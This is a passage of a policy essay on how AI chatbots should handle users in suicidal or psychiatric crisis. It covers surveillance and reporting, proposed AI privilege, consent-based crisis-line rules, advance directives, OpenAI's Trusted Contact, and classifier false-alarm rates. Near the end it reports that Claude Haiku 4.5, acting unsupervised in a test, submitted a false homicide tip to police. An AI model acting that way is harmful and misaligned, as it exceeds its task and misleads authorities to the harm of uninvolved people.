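The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes makes the most direct objection in an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post republished as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), saying that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". She was discussing violence after a mass shooting in British Columbia by a ChatGPT user, and she admitted that the possibility of AI helping people plan mass killings is "not easy to dismiss". That concession doesn't support reporting Ruth, who threatens nobody. But Younes objects to compelling companies, so her argument is weaker against a company such as OpenAI that already scans conversations by choice.

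In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more lawsuits over when companies must report users to the police, but she doesn't take a side.

A California bill is an example of how the law might compel chatbot operators to intervene. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyzes the version introduced in April, which would require operators of companion chatbots to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions". After the first such expression, the chatbot would show a warning and the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. At that point, the operator's policy could include telling "appropriate contacts or authorities". The pause is meant to interrupt brooding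 and send the user to a person. For someone who won't call a helpline, the pause would also end the only conversation they were having.

### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

Sam Altman has proposed a legal remedy for part of this problem. The law review article *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* quotes his June 2025 post suggesting an "AI privilege", which would protect conversations with an AI much as the law protects those with a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege lets a person keep a communication out of court, and users have no general one for their chats. In February 2026 a federal judge let prosecutors use an executive's conversations with Claude about his defense, partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

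Critics doubt that AI chats are comparable to privileged conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* reports the argument that privileges protect relationships with professional duties, which AI companies don't have. It adds that a company can hardly ask courts to stay out of chats it reads for its own business purposes. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire says he could imagine a privilege for chatbots that openly act as a doctor or lawyer, but he considers protecting every chat like a psychiatric session a very different proposal.

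The proposed privilege would only partly protect a user in crisis. It would keep the custody lawyer away from Ruth's messages, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from reading them or calling her sister. Therapists' confidentiality also has exceptions. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), Ryan Calo of the University of Washington points out that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt must warn that person, and he wonders whether the same should apply when people use a chatbot as a therapist. Altman's comparison of chatbots to therapists could therefore lead to more reporting.

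A technical barrier would also protect the user from the company. The International Center for Law & Economics describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer where a model can process a conversation without the provider being able to read it. An assistant running there could still notice that a user was suicidal and talk to them about it, but no reviewer would see the conversation unless someone sent it out of the sealed area. The user wouldn't have to rely only on the company's promise to keep the conversation private.

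### Trans Lifeline's rule

Trans Lifeline, a crisis line whose operators are all trans, has for years let callers who are in danger only from themselves decide whether it calls the authorities, which is the kind of rule this position recommends. According to its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, operators will call only if the caller asks them to, there is a credible threat to somebody else, or the law on child abuse requires it.

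Some of the reasons against forced rescue are specific to trans callers. A visit from emergency services can reveal to parents that a young person is trans, and the parents may then throw them out. A record of forced hospitalization can make it harder to get gender-affirming surgery. Other reasons apply to almost anyone. Armed police may injure or kill the person they came to help, and a poor person can lose their home because of an ambulance bill. Trans Lifeline argues that forced rescue can increase the risk of suicide, because shame, rejection and poverty are among the things that make its callers suicidal.

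The organization also surveyed about 800 trans people in 2015. Around 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those, or over a third of everyone surveyed, said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency workers because of a crisis call. One in five had been put on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Callers also told operators that they would not feel comfortable talking even about walking the dog unless the operators promised not to call the authorities.

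The survey is good evidence that many trans people feared hotlines and that some had reason to. It can't show whether more callers survive under Trans Lifeline's rule, and the organization gives no figures for its claim that its approach succeeds more often. 988 Lifeline (2024) recommends safety plans and mobile crisis teams where possible and accepts that police may do little to prevent suicide, but it still allows action without consent to save a life.

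Trans Lifeline's *Fact Sheet* (2023) reports that most hotlines send responders without consent in some cases, and that most of their policies tell operators not to tell the caller that help is coming. Even supporters of intervention should take this complaint seriously. A company that intends to call someone could at least say so before the user confides in it. When OpenAI disclosed that it reported some users to the police, Futurism asked how the company would find a user's exact location, and how it would stop pranksters from making threats in someone else's name to get police to raid that person's home.

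An AI company can't simply copy Trans Lifeline's rule against sending the police. Trans Lifeline's callers still have a trained person on the phone who has been through something similar, while a user whose assistant tells no one is left with software. Wilcox's proposal to let a trained human join the chat comes closest to what Trans Lifeline offers.

### Detecting, responding and telling someone

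People who object to "AI surveillance" of users in crisis may object to different things. Some may not want the company to search for crises at all. Others may accept the search as long as the response stays inside the conversation, and others may object only to telling someone else without the user's consent.

The argument for a ban on searching for these signs is based on privacy. Under a ban, an assistant could still respond to a user who wrote that they wanted to die, because the model has to read a message to answer it. The company would give up the separate classifier and the stored flags, so it would lose most of its chance of noticing a slow decline like Colin's. The new state laws already rule out such a ban for companion chatbots where suicide is concerned, while current practice on missed medicines is roughly what a ban would require.

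An assistant that responds only within the conversation can still do everything Mill allowed. It can ask, explain, plead and show a helpline, and Anthropic's banner works much like this. Some of the privacy objection remains, because a classifier still scans everyone's messages, but a flag that disappears with the conversation can't be produced in court.

A rule against telling others without consent is even more permissive, since the assistant may contact Ruth's sister if Ruth agrees. Such a rule still allows the assistant to look for danger. Trans Lifeline has a policy of this kind, and its operators listen for danger all the time. A company could also report danger without searching for it. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* describes a proposal under which human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of violence, but companies would have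 no general duty to monitor.

The easiest version to defend combines the objectors' last two demands. The assistant notices what signs it can, tells the user, and involves another person only if the user agrees. This falls short of complete privacy, but its defenders don't have to argue that an assistant should ignore a suicidal user.

### When the user may not be able to decide

These arguments assume an adult who can make the decision. Cardozo limited the right to people of "sound mind", and Mill made exceptions for children and for people too delirious or agitated to think. Someone in psychosis may be unable to weigh the choice, and so may someone in a crisis who can't imagine ever feeling different, so leaving the decision to them might not respect their judgment at all.

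Defenders of the user's choice reply that the law presumes capacity until someone shows otherwise, and that a chatbot is badly placed to do so. In Ms B's case, even psychiatrists who could question her in person changed their assessments. One found on April 10, 2001 that she had capacity, and a second agreed the next day. On April 12, after staff had begun preparing to turn off her ventilator, the second changed her report, and the first then changed his to match. In August a third psychiatrist found her competent. An assistant has only typed messages, some of which may be jokes or fiction.

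Butler-Sloss also warned doctors not to treat a choice they strongly disagree with as proof of incapacity. She didn't think mixed feelings proved it either. Ms B had said she was relieved when the doctors called off the preparations, and the judge accepted her explanation that she had been spared some painful goodbyes. Sophie's ambivalence is a good reason to talk to her, but by this standard it doesn't show that she lacked the capacity to decide.

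The reply works better against an assistant that declares a user incompetent than against one that asks a clinician to assess the user's capacity. Butler-Sloss told hospitals to resolve doubts about capacity as soon as possible, and to care for the patient in their best interests in the meantime. She also cited the rule that a more serious decision requires greater capacity. English law does not require doctors to stand back when they are unsure, and an assistant's poor judgment of capacity is as much a reason to involve someone better qualified as it is to do nothing.

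But a hospital patient is already in a bed, whereas a company would have to send someone to the user's home to provide care in the meantime, and that can do harm before anyone has made an assessment. Butler-Sloss's guidance also suggests a gentler course. She wanted doctors to keep the patient fully informed and, if they needed an outside expert, to make the referral jointly with the patient if possible. An assistant could explain its concern to the user, offer to contact a counselor with them, and ask again an hour later.

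A defender of this position has to accept that some users will say no every time, and that some of those will lack capacity and die. The defense would be that other people survive because they told an assistant something they would never have told a system that reports them. Sophie's mother suspects that Sophie hid the truth from her therapist out of a similar fear of being reported. If many people survive this way, the rule may prevent more deaths than it allows, but it is very hard to defend for anyone with a suicide plan if few do.

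Ruth's case is easier. The decision is hers as long as she understands the risk. If a delusion about the tablets stops her from understanding it, respect for her choice no longer gives the company much reason to keep quiet. The remaining reasons are that the company may have misread her and that whoever it calls may make things worse.

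## The case for acting only as the user arranged in advance

Ruth could settle some of these questions herself if somebody asked her while she was well. She could tell her assistant that she has stopped the antipsychotic, that she accepts the risk, and that nobody else needs to know. She could also ask it to text her sister the same day if she ever writes that the tablets were a way of tracking her. The company would still have to recognize the sign, but it would not have to decide on its own whether she had lost the capacity to choose, or guess whom she would want it to contact.

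Psychiatric patients have made such arrangements for decades. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person writes down while well how they want clinicians to treat them if they lose capacity. A joint crisis plan is a similar document that the patient negotiates with their clinical team. Some directives, called self-binding directives or Ulysses contracts, ask clinicians to overrule the patient's own refusal during a future episode. The second name refers to the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast as they sailed past the Sirens and to ignore his pleas to be untied. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

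### Overruling a later self

*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) retells the story of Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia. She does well on her medication and has few side effects, but every so often she decides she has been well long enough to stop taking it. She becomes distrustful, hears voices, and ends up living on the street until a police officer takes her to an emergency room. Then she recovers, goes back to work, and eventually stops taking her medication again.

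Suppose Lucy signs an agreement while she is well, asking her doctors to treat her as soon as the distrust returns. When it does, she may still have capacity and refuse. If the doctors wait until she loses capacity, they may be too late to prevent the relapse. If they treat her at once, they overrule a competent adult, which the judge in Ms B's case would not let a hospital do. Patients can normally withdraw consent at any time before treatment starts, so it isn't obvious why Lucy's earlier agreement should count for more than her current refusal.

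Standing and Lawlor answer that competence comes in degrees. Lucy might pass the usual test in both months and still reason much better in March. They suggest either comparing her competence in the two months or requiring more competence for a refusal that contradicts a careful agreement. The comparison alone isn't enough to justify overruling her refusal, since most people reason better when rested, and nobody thinks a decision made then overrules a later one made when tired. But Standing and Lawlor also rely on Lucy's history of the same relapse, which is why she wrote the agreement.

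They also ask which decision better protects what matters most to the person. This seems easy for Lucy, because a relapse means losing the work and the life she has built. It is harder when someone values the illness itself, because the well self isn't automatically the real one. In a survey described below, one person with bipolar disorder wrote that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life forward in important ways, and that no psychiatrist would believe it.

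Another answer is that respecting people means letting them shape their lives over months and years, as well as letting them have what they want now. Lucy will have to live with the results of September's decision long after the episode ends. The ethicist Guy Widdershoven similarly treats the contract as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to control recurring crises. This describes well how a plan might improve from one episode to the next, but it doesn't help a nurse decide what to do when Lucy refuses the tablet.

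The most practical answer uses soft paternalism. Standing and Lawlor note that Ulysses's crew could promise to let him return to the Sirens later, once he could no longer hear them. The restraint is temporary, and Lucy can cancel the agreement when she is well, which fits Feinberg's limits on how long restraint may last.

Critics worry more about abuse than about philosophical questions of what a self is. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles on these directives. The argument that they promote the patient's autonomy appeared in 38 articles, and the argument that they could diminish it appeared in 26. Thirteen raised the danger that other people would pressure a patient into accepting treatment. Some critics compare the directives to selling oneself into slavery, a contract Mill refused to recognize. Two weeks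 of treatment that the patient can decline to arrange again is very different from slavery, but the worry about pressure is legitimate.

Nearly all of this debate is about locking people up and medicating them by force. Texting Ruth's sister is a much smaller intrusion, so it needs much less justification. Someone can consistently reject self-binding for forced injections and accept it for a text message.

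### What people with bipolar disorder want

The best evidence on whether patients want such arrangements is a British survey. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from people on the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. One question was whether it was a good idea for staff to respect a person's care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% answered definitely or probably yes, and 10% no.

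The researchers then looked at the reasons 565 respondents gave. Of the 463 supporters among them, 89% wrote that illness distorted their thinking. One, who already gave staff permission to detain them when necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 thought that what they wanted while unwell was still valid. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another opponent had a controlling family and feared being held to a plan forever. Many supporters knew from experience what detention involved, since 36% had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents.

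The 77% can't be generalized to everyone with bipolar disorder, because only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those who did were mostly white British and well educated. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have influenced the answers. And most respondents seemed to assume that they would clearly have lost capacity by the time anyone overruled them, so the survey is weaker evidence about Lucy in September. Still, it makes it hard to claim that doctors want self-binding and patients don't.

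### Whether advance plans work

Researchers have tested advance plans mainly by counting involuntary hospital admissions. Henderson, Flood and colleagues reported the first encouraging result, from England, in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (2004). They recruited 160 people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder who had been in hospital in the previous two years, and offered a joint crisis plan to half of them, chosen at random. A project worker brought each patient together with their psychiatrist and care coordinator to discuss signs of relapse, treatments and what to do in an emergency, and the patient made the final decision about what went into the plan. Over 15 months, 13% of those offered a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of those given information leaflets.

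That is a large difference, but it is based on 10 people in one group and 21 in the other. Compulsion was also a secondary outcome. The differences in the trial's main outcomes, hospital admissions and time spent in hospital, could have been due to chance. Only 36% of the eligible patients took part, and some of those who declined said that nobody would take notice of a plan.

A much larger trial, CRIMSON, did not repeat the result. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, randomly assigned 569 patients across 64 English mental health teams to be offered a plan or not. Doctors detained 18% of those offered one and 20% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Patients with plans reported slightly better relationships with their clinicians.

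The researchers found that some sites hadn't fully carried out the plans, and that some teams had folded them into routine meetings that paid little attention to what the patient wanted. *Advance decision-making in mental health* adds that the facilitator in the 2004 trial was a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while the facilitators in CRIMSON were more junior and didn't know the staff. This explanation is plausible, but people proposed it after seeing the results. A simpler possibility is that the first trial was small and its favorable result was due to chance.

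*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), a French trial, makes luck a less plausible explanation. It followed 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been committed to hospital in the previous year. Half received an advance directive form and the offer of help from a peer worker, a trained person who has also experienced mental illness. Within a year, 27.0% of this group had another compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. These figures come from hospital records, so they aren't affected by the many missed interviews at the end of the study.

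The share of people admitted to hospital for any reason hardly differed between the groups (35.7% and 39.9%). The directives may therefore have worked by making people more willing to be admitted voluntarily, rather than by preventing crises. Of the 196 people offered help with a directive, only 55% completed one and only 29 used one in a crisis. The trial also can't separate the effect of the document from that of time with a sympathetic peer.

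Pooled results point in the same direction as the French result. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two earlier meta-analyses, which found reductions of 25% and 23% in compulsory admission. On balance, advance plans probably reduce compulsion when somebody helps the patient write one and the staff take it seriously. None of these trials tested software alerts or was designed to measure deaths.

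Staff often don't see the plan at all. *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* (Nomura and Kanou, 2026) cites research in which staff consulted psychiatric advance directives in only about 20% of crises. When they did, the care matched the instructions 67% of the time. In south London, one hospital trust had helped people write 77 "advance choice documents" by mid-2026. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that patients there doubted anyone would open or honor theirs in a crisis.

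An AI assistant could do better on this point because it would have access to Ruth's instruction during the conversation that triggers it. But it would lack the senior nurse or peer worker, who may be the reason the plans helped.

### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's nearest equivalent to an advance directive is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026. It works in six steps.

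1. The user opens the settings, enters the name and email address of one adult, and ticks a consent box. A phone number is optional. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the person first and suggests some wording.
2. The contact has one week to accept the invitation. Until they do, the feature is off. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern.
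4. If they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user, before any reviewer sees the conversation, that it may notify the contact. It encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to begin.
5. Trained reviewers assess the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It tells them that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in.

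The fourth step does the most to respect the user. It lets them call their brother before the company does, and they don't find out only afterwards that strangers read their messages. The last step is less predictable. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide, help the person reach a helpline, and call emergency services if the danger is immediate. That advice is sensible, but a user who agreed to a text message may not have realized that it could lead to a call for an ambulance.

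Trusted Contact is not a Ulysses contract, because a user can remove the contact in the settings at any time, and OpenAI's instructions mention no waiting period. The contact gets a brief notice of the removal, without the reason, which might prompt a worried friend to call. The user also can't choose which signals trigger an alert, so Ruth couldn't add hearing voices or missed tablets.

### Whether people will sign up

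An advance arrangement helps only people who make one. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked into how users learn about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in September. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT set up an account, and the app didn't mention it to her either. When she asked the voice assistant about it, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

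OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations but that the company was working on it. It described "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell what share of users have a contact. A spokesperson also said that in text conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. That is late to start the process, and the contact still has a week to reply. Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins researcher, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

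Some of the people the feature is meant for want it. Ursula Whiteside's organization runs peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in the year, members said it would help to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. Members of her groups are more likely than most people to favor the feature, because they have already learned to turn to others in a crisis.

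Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that others will follow. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that everyone would be better off without them, so they would avoid asking a friend to be on call. Lockman adds that clinicians are trained to help patients work out who their contacts should be, and that a chatbot doesn't replace that process. She still sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

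Her objection is strongest against a prompt that appears in the middle of a crisis. An advance arrangement is meant to be made while the user is well and may not feel like a burden. That helps less for people whose depression has lasted for years and who have no clearly good month in which to sign up.

### A sample instruction for lithium and mania

A user could make a fuller arrangement than Trusted Contact. Nadia, another invented user, has bipolar disorder and has had two manic episodes. In the second, she slept three hours a night and spent her savings in nine days. She takes lithium, which lowers the risk of another episode, and stopping it suddenly raises that risk. When she is calm, she sits down with her psychiatric nurse and her sister Leila and writes an instruction for her AI assistant.

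She lists four early signs from her own history:

- sleeping less than five hours for three nights without feeling tired
- planning a purchase of more than $1,000 that she has never mentioned before
- starting two new business projects in a week
- writing that Leila is jealous and wants to hold her back

Standing and Lawlor list more general warning signs of relapse, such as changes in mood, personality and priorities. Nadia's signs are narrower because an assistant can notice a plan to buy a boat but would find it hard to tell whether her personality had changed.

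| What the assistant notices | What it does first | Whom it tells, and when | Can Nadia stop the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She missed one or two doses | Gives her the nurse's advice on missed doses | Nobody | No message to stop |
| She has taken no lithium for three days, and no doctor told her to pause | Asks why and suggests calling the clinic | The nurse, after 48 hours | Yes |
| Two of her signs within five days | Tells her what it noticed and asks how she is | Leila, after 24 hours | She can postpone it once, by a day |
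| Three days without lithium and two of her signs | Tells her what it noticed and whom it will contact | Leila and the nurse, after two hours | No |

The periods are only examples, and a nurse who knew Nadia might change all of them.

**The signals.** The assistant counts a dose as missed only if Nadia says so, because she may be on holiday if she doesn't open the app for a week. The exception for a doctor's advice matters because too much lithium is poisonous, and doctors sometimes tell patients to pause it when they are vomiting or dehydrated. Nadia asks for two signs because each has innocent explanations, and even two together will sometimes be a false alarm.

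If Nadia stops taking her lithium, the assistant tells her nurse, who can discuss side effects and arrange a blood test. It tells Leila about warning signs in Nadia's sleep and spending, because Leila can come over that evening. Both have agreed to this, and the nurse has given an address that somebody checks at weekends. The message explains that Nadia asked for it when she was well and names the signs, but it includes nothing else she wrote. Nadia has also ruled out any contact with her employer or her ex-husband.

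Three days without lithium are worrying but seldom an emergency by themselves, so Nadia gets two days to sort it out before the message goes to Leila. If the signs appear as well, she could lose a great deal of money or her job during a wait that long, so the delay is only two hours. That still gives her time to learn about the message and call Leila before it arrives.

Nadia decides that cancelling her plan will take effect after 14 days, or immediately if her nurse has spoken to her and thinks she is well. She wants to be able to leave a bad plan, but if she could cancel everything with one tap, she would probably do it in the first week of an episode, when she feels better than she has in years. She can, however, remove a person from the list at once, because Leila might become someone she has good reason to fear. The message then goes only to the nurse.

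This satisfies Standing and Lawlor's condition that people must remain free to change their minds later. Nadia's instruction expires after a year unless she renews it, and she, Leila and the nurse review it after every alert. This addresses a common worry in the bipolar survey, that a plan will be out of date when staff use it. Writing the instruction with the nurse gives some protection against the risk that Nadia was already unwell when she signed it or that somebody pushed her into it. A consent box in an app's settings gives much less protection.

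Unlike Ulysses, Nadia can escape her arrangement by deleting the app, or by opening a new account and talking about the boat there. If the assistant treated her disappearance as a warning sign, it would alert Leila whenever Nadia got bored and stopped using it. Her instruction can therefore slow her down only if she keeps talking to the assistant on her original account.

### People with no arrangement

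Nadia can write a good instruction because she has been ill before, knows her own signs and has people she trusts. Colin has no such history or diagnosis, doesn't know that shorter messages late at night might mean anything, and has no reason to look for the setting. The same is true of anyone heading for a first episode of psychosis or mania. Standing and Lawlor limit their argument to people who have relapsed before.

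Lonely people may confide in an assistant because they have no one else, so a feature that requires them to name a contact would help them least. Some people, including a number of Trans Lifeline's callers, are in danger from their own families. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature also excludes people under 18 and everyone using a business or university workspace.

Many people who could benefit from an advance plan never write one. *Digital advance care planning with severe mental illness* describes uptake of mental health plans as limited despite widespread interest. Almost half of the French patients who were offered a peer worker's help didn't complete a directive. The share who complete a plan will probably be smaller if users are only offered a button in a settings menu.

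Asking every adult when they open an account, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, would reach far more of them. It would also distinguish people who refused from people who were never asked. If Ruth, while well, tells ChatGPT to contact nobody under any circumstances, that is also an advance instruction, and supporters of this approach have to give it the same weight as Nadia's.

Supporters of this view still need a rule for a user who made no choice in advance and now describes a plan to die on a particular date. If the assistant may act only on prior instructions, it can plead with that user and offer a helpline, but it can't tell anyone, so the result is the same as leaving the decision with the user. Supporters who can't accept that have to adopt an emergency exception from the protective view and defend it using that view's arguments.

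## How well can an assistant tell that someone is in danger or off treatment?

An emergency exception is useful only if the assistant can recognize an emergency. When Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, the message was plainly about suicide, but nobody could have told from it whether she would make an attempt. Ruth's assistant has to work out whether she is taking a drug that she may mention only twice a year. A model that is good at recognizing suicidal talk may still be bad at predicting attempts or noticing missed tablets.

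### Recognizing talk of suicide

Current models usually notice when a user is talking about suicide. Nix (2026) reported in the October TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a paper released the same month by the AI data and testing company Scale AI, describes this pattern in detail. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a checklist for each of what a good reply should do. Three AI models then marked the replies of 25 models against the checklists. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis and the best met 93.3%, though Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, met only 20.2%.

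The referrals were less complete. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, its reply lacked at least one step toward help that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. TIME's headline overstates the problem. In the 200 of these conversations that the researchers examined, the model named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%. That 5.5% works out to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognized the crisis.

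The longer checklist may not lead to better help. Longer replies tended to score higher, and the top model's median reply was 747 words, which a user in Sophie's state might well ignore. More worryingly, the models did about equally well whether the user was contemplating harm, planning it or acting on it. Anyone who wants an assistant to respond differently to a definite plan, as Sophie's mother does, would hope to see a difference between these stages.

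Every conversation in *DistressBench* involves a crisis, so a model that treated every user as suicidal would get full marks for recognition. The test therefore measures sensitivity, the share of real cases that a system catches, but not specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly does not flag.

Assistants miss more crises when the signs are indirect. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test about people caring for a relative, found that four models caught on average 36.9% of explicit crisis statements and 13.8% of hints, such as a user saying they don't know how much longer they can go on. The test had only 17 scenarios, another model graded the responses, and newer models have replaced all four. The low rates are probably a poor guide to how today's assistants perform, but all four models did worse on hints, and Colin has given only hints.

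AI companies publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the safety score for replies to mental health prompts rose from 0.273 to 0.926 with an October 2025 update. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate of appropriate replies in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm at 94%, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary mentions updated graders, so the 64% isn't directly comparable with the 86% that Anthropic reported earlier for Opus 4.5.

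Newer models aren't always better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports some regressions in conversations about suicide, which the company largely dealt with by changing the standing instructions it gives Claude on its own site. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

All these scores measure the quality of the model's replies. A kind reply that includes a helpline scores well, but sending an alert also requires finding that conversation among a very large number of ordinary ones.

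Better evidence comes from real users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 conversations from people who had agreed to research use. An AI judge reviewed each conversation four times, and clinical psychologists checked those the judge had flagged but the app's safety classifier had not. They found no case of suicide risk in which the user got no crisis resources. Three mentions of self-injury got no crisis resources, equal to 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged.

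This is a good result, though four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. They call the 0.38% a lower bound because psychologists didn't read any conversation that both the judge and the classifier had missed. The figure also covers only missed cases, so it doesn't show how often the app offered crisis resources to people who didn't need them.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a million people use an assistant in a week, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) show real signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, or 9,985. Only about 12% of the 11,335 alarms are correct, a share called the positive predictive value.

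Catching every real case would raise the share of correct alarms to only 13%, because nearly all the errors come from the huge group of people who are fine. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would leave 999 false alarms, and about 57% of all alarms would be correct.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a real filter in this range, which the health technology company Verily built. On 1,800 simulated messages, it had 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. On 794 messages from a dataset Verily did not make, sensitivity was 98.2% but specificity fell to 85.9%. The table applies these rates, and some invented ones, to a million users.

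| Example | Real cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal signs, basic classifier | 1,500 | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Suicidal signs, better specificity | 1,500 | 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Verily's filter, its own messages | 1,500 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1,485 | 7,988 | 16% |
| Verily's filter, outside messages | 1,500 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1,473 | 140,789 | 1% |
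| Signs of psychosis or mania | 700 | 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Suicidal signs in a therapy app | 40,000 | 90% | 99% | 36,000 | 9,600 | 79% |

The Verily rows are rough estimates. The 1% figure is probably too pessimistic, because the outside messages were all related to mental health and so were harder to judge than the requests about recipes and spreadsheets that make up most of an assistant's work. But Verily measured its rates per message. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a one in three chance of setting off the filter at least once, even at 99.2% specificity.

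The last row uses the rate at which the AI judge marked Ash conversations, about 4%. A classifier whose alerts are right one time in eight in a general assistant could be right four times in five in an app for people seeking therapy. Good results from a therapy app are therefore a poor guide to how the same alerts would perform in ChatGPT.

The 0.15% is itself an estimate from an automated classifier, and small errors matter a lot when the rate is that low. If the classifier wrongly counted one user in a thousand, about two-thirds of the users it counted would be mistakes. The real rate might then be nearer 0.06%, and only about 5% of the alarms in the first row would be correct.

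How much false alarms matter depends on what the company does in response to an alarm. In the first row, there are about seven false alarms for every correct one. A helpline banner is still worth showing at that rate, since the seven people who don't need it can close it. Alerting a relative has to do enough good in the one real case to outweigh frightening seven families without cause, and sending the police has to do much more good than that.

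### What human reviewers could handle

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. For a billion users, the basic classifier would produce about 11.3 million alarms a week and the more specific one about 2.3 million. If reviewers spend five minutes on each case and 30 hours a week on this work, the company would need roughly 31,000 reviewers for the basic classifier or 6,500 for the more specific one, and more to finish every case within an hour on a busy night. In 2025 OpenAI described the people who reviewed threats to others as "a small team".

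Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose they confirm 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 90% of the false ones. They would pass on 1,215 true alarms and 999 false ones from the 11,335 in the first example, so about 55% of those they passed on would be correct. They would also dismiss 135 people with real signs, in addition to the 150 the classifier missed.

Real reviewers may do worse than this, because they read the same words that caused the classifier's errors and can't ask the user what they meant. A second model could filter the cases before people see them. Ash's safety system works roughly this way, with a fast classifier tuned to miss very little and a slower language model that checks what it flags. A company could also ask the user before it sends anything to a reviewer, which takes almost no effort and would clear up many misunderstandings.

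Removing people from the process altogether would be reckless. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 test, which did not concern a user, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police site while working unsupervised on the web.

### Fiction, jokes and dialect

Whether a flag is an error can depend on the response it triggers. Anthropic's classifier is working as intended when a novelist's chapter about suicide brings up the helpline banner. The same flag would be a false alarm if it led to a phone call to the novelist's husband.

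A company can't simply exempt fiction either, because people sometimes write about themselves under another name. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. But they would still write creative pieces about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. They also occasionally helped with farewell notes, as ChatGPT did for Sophie.

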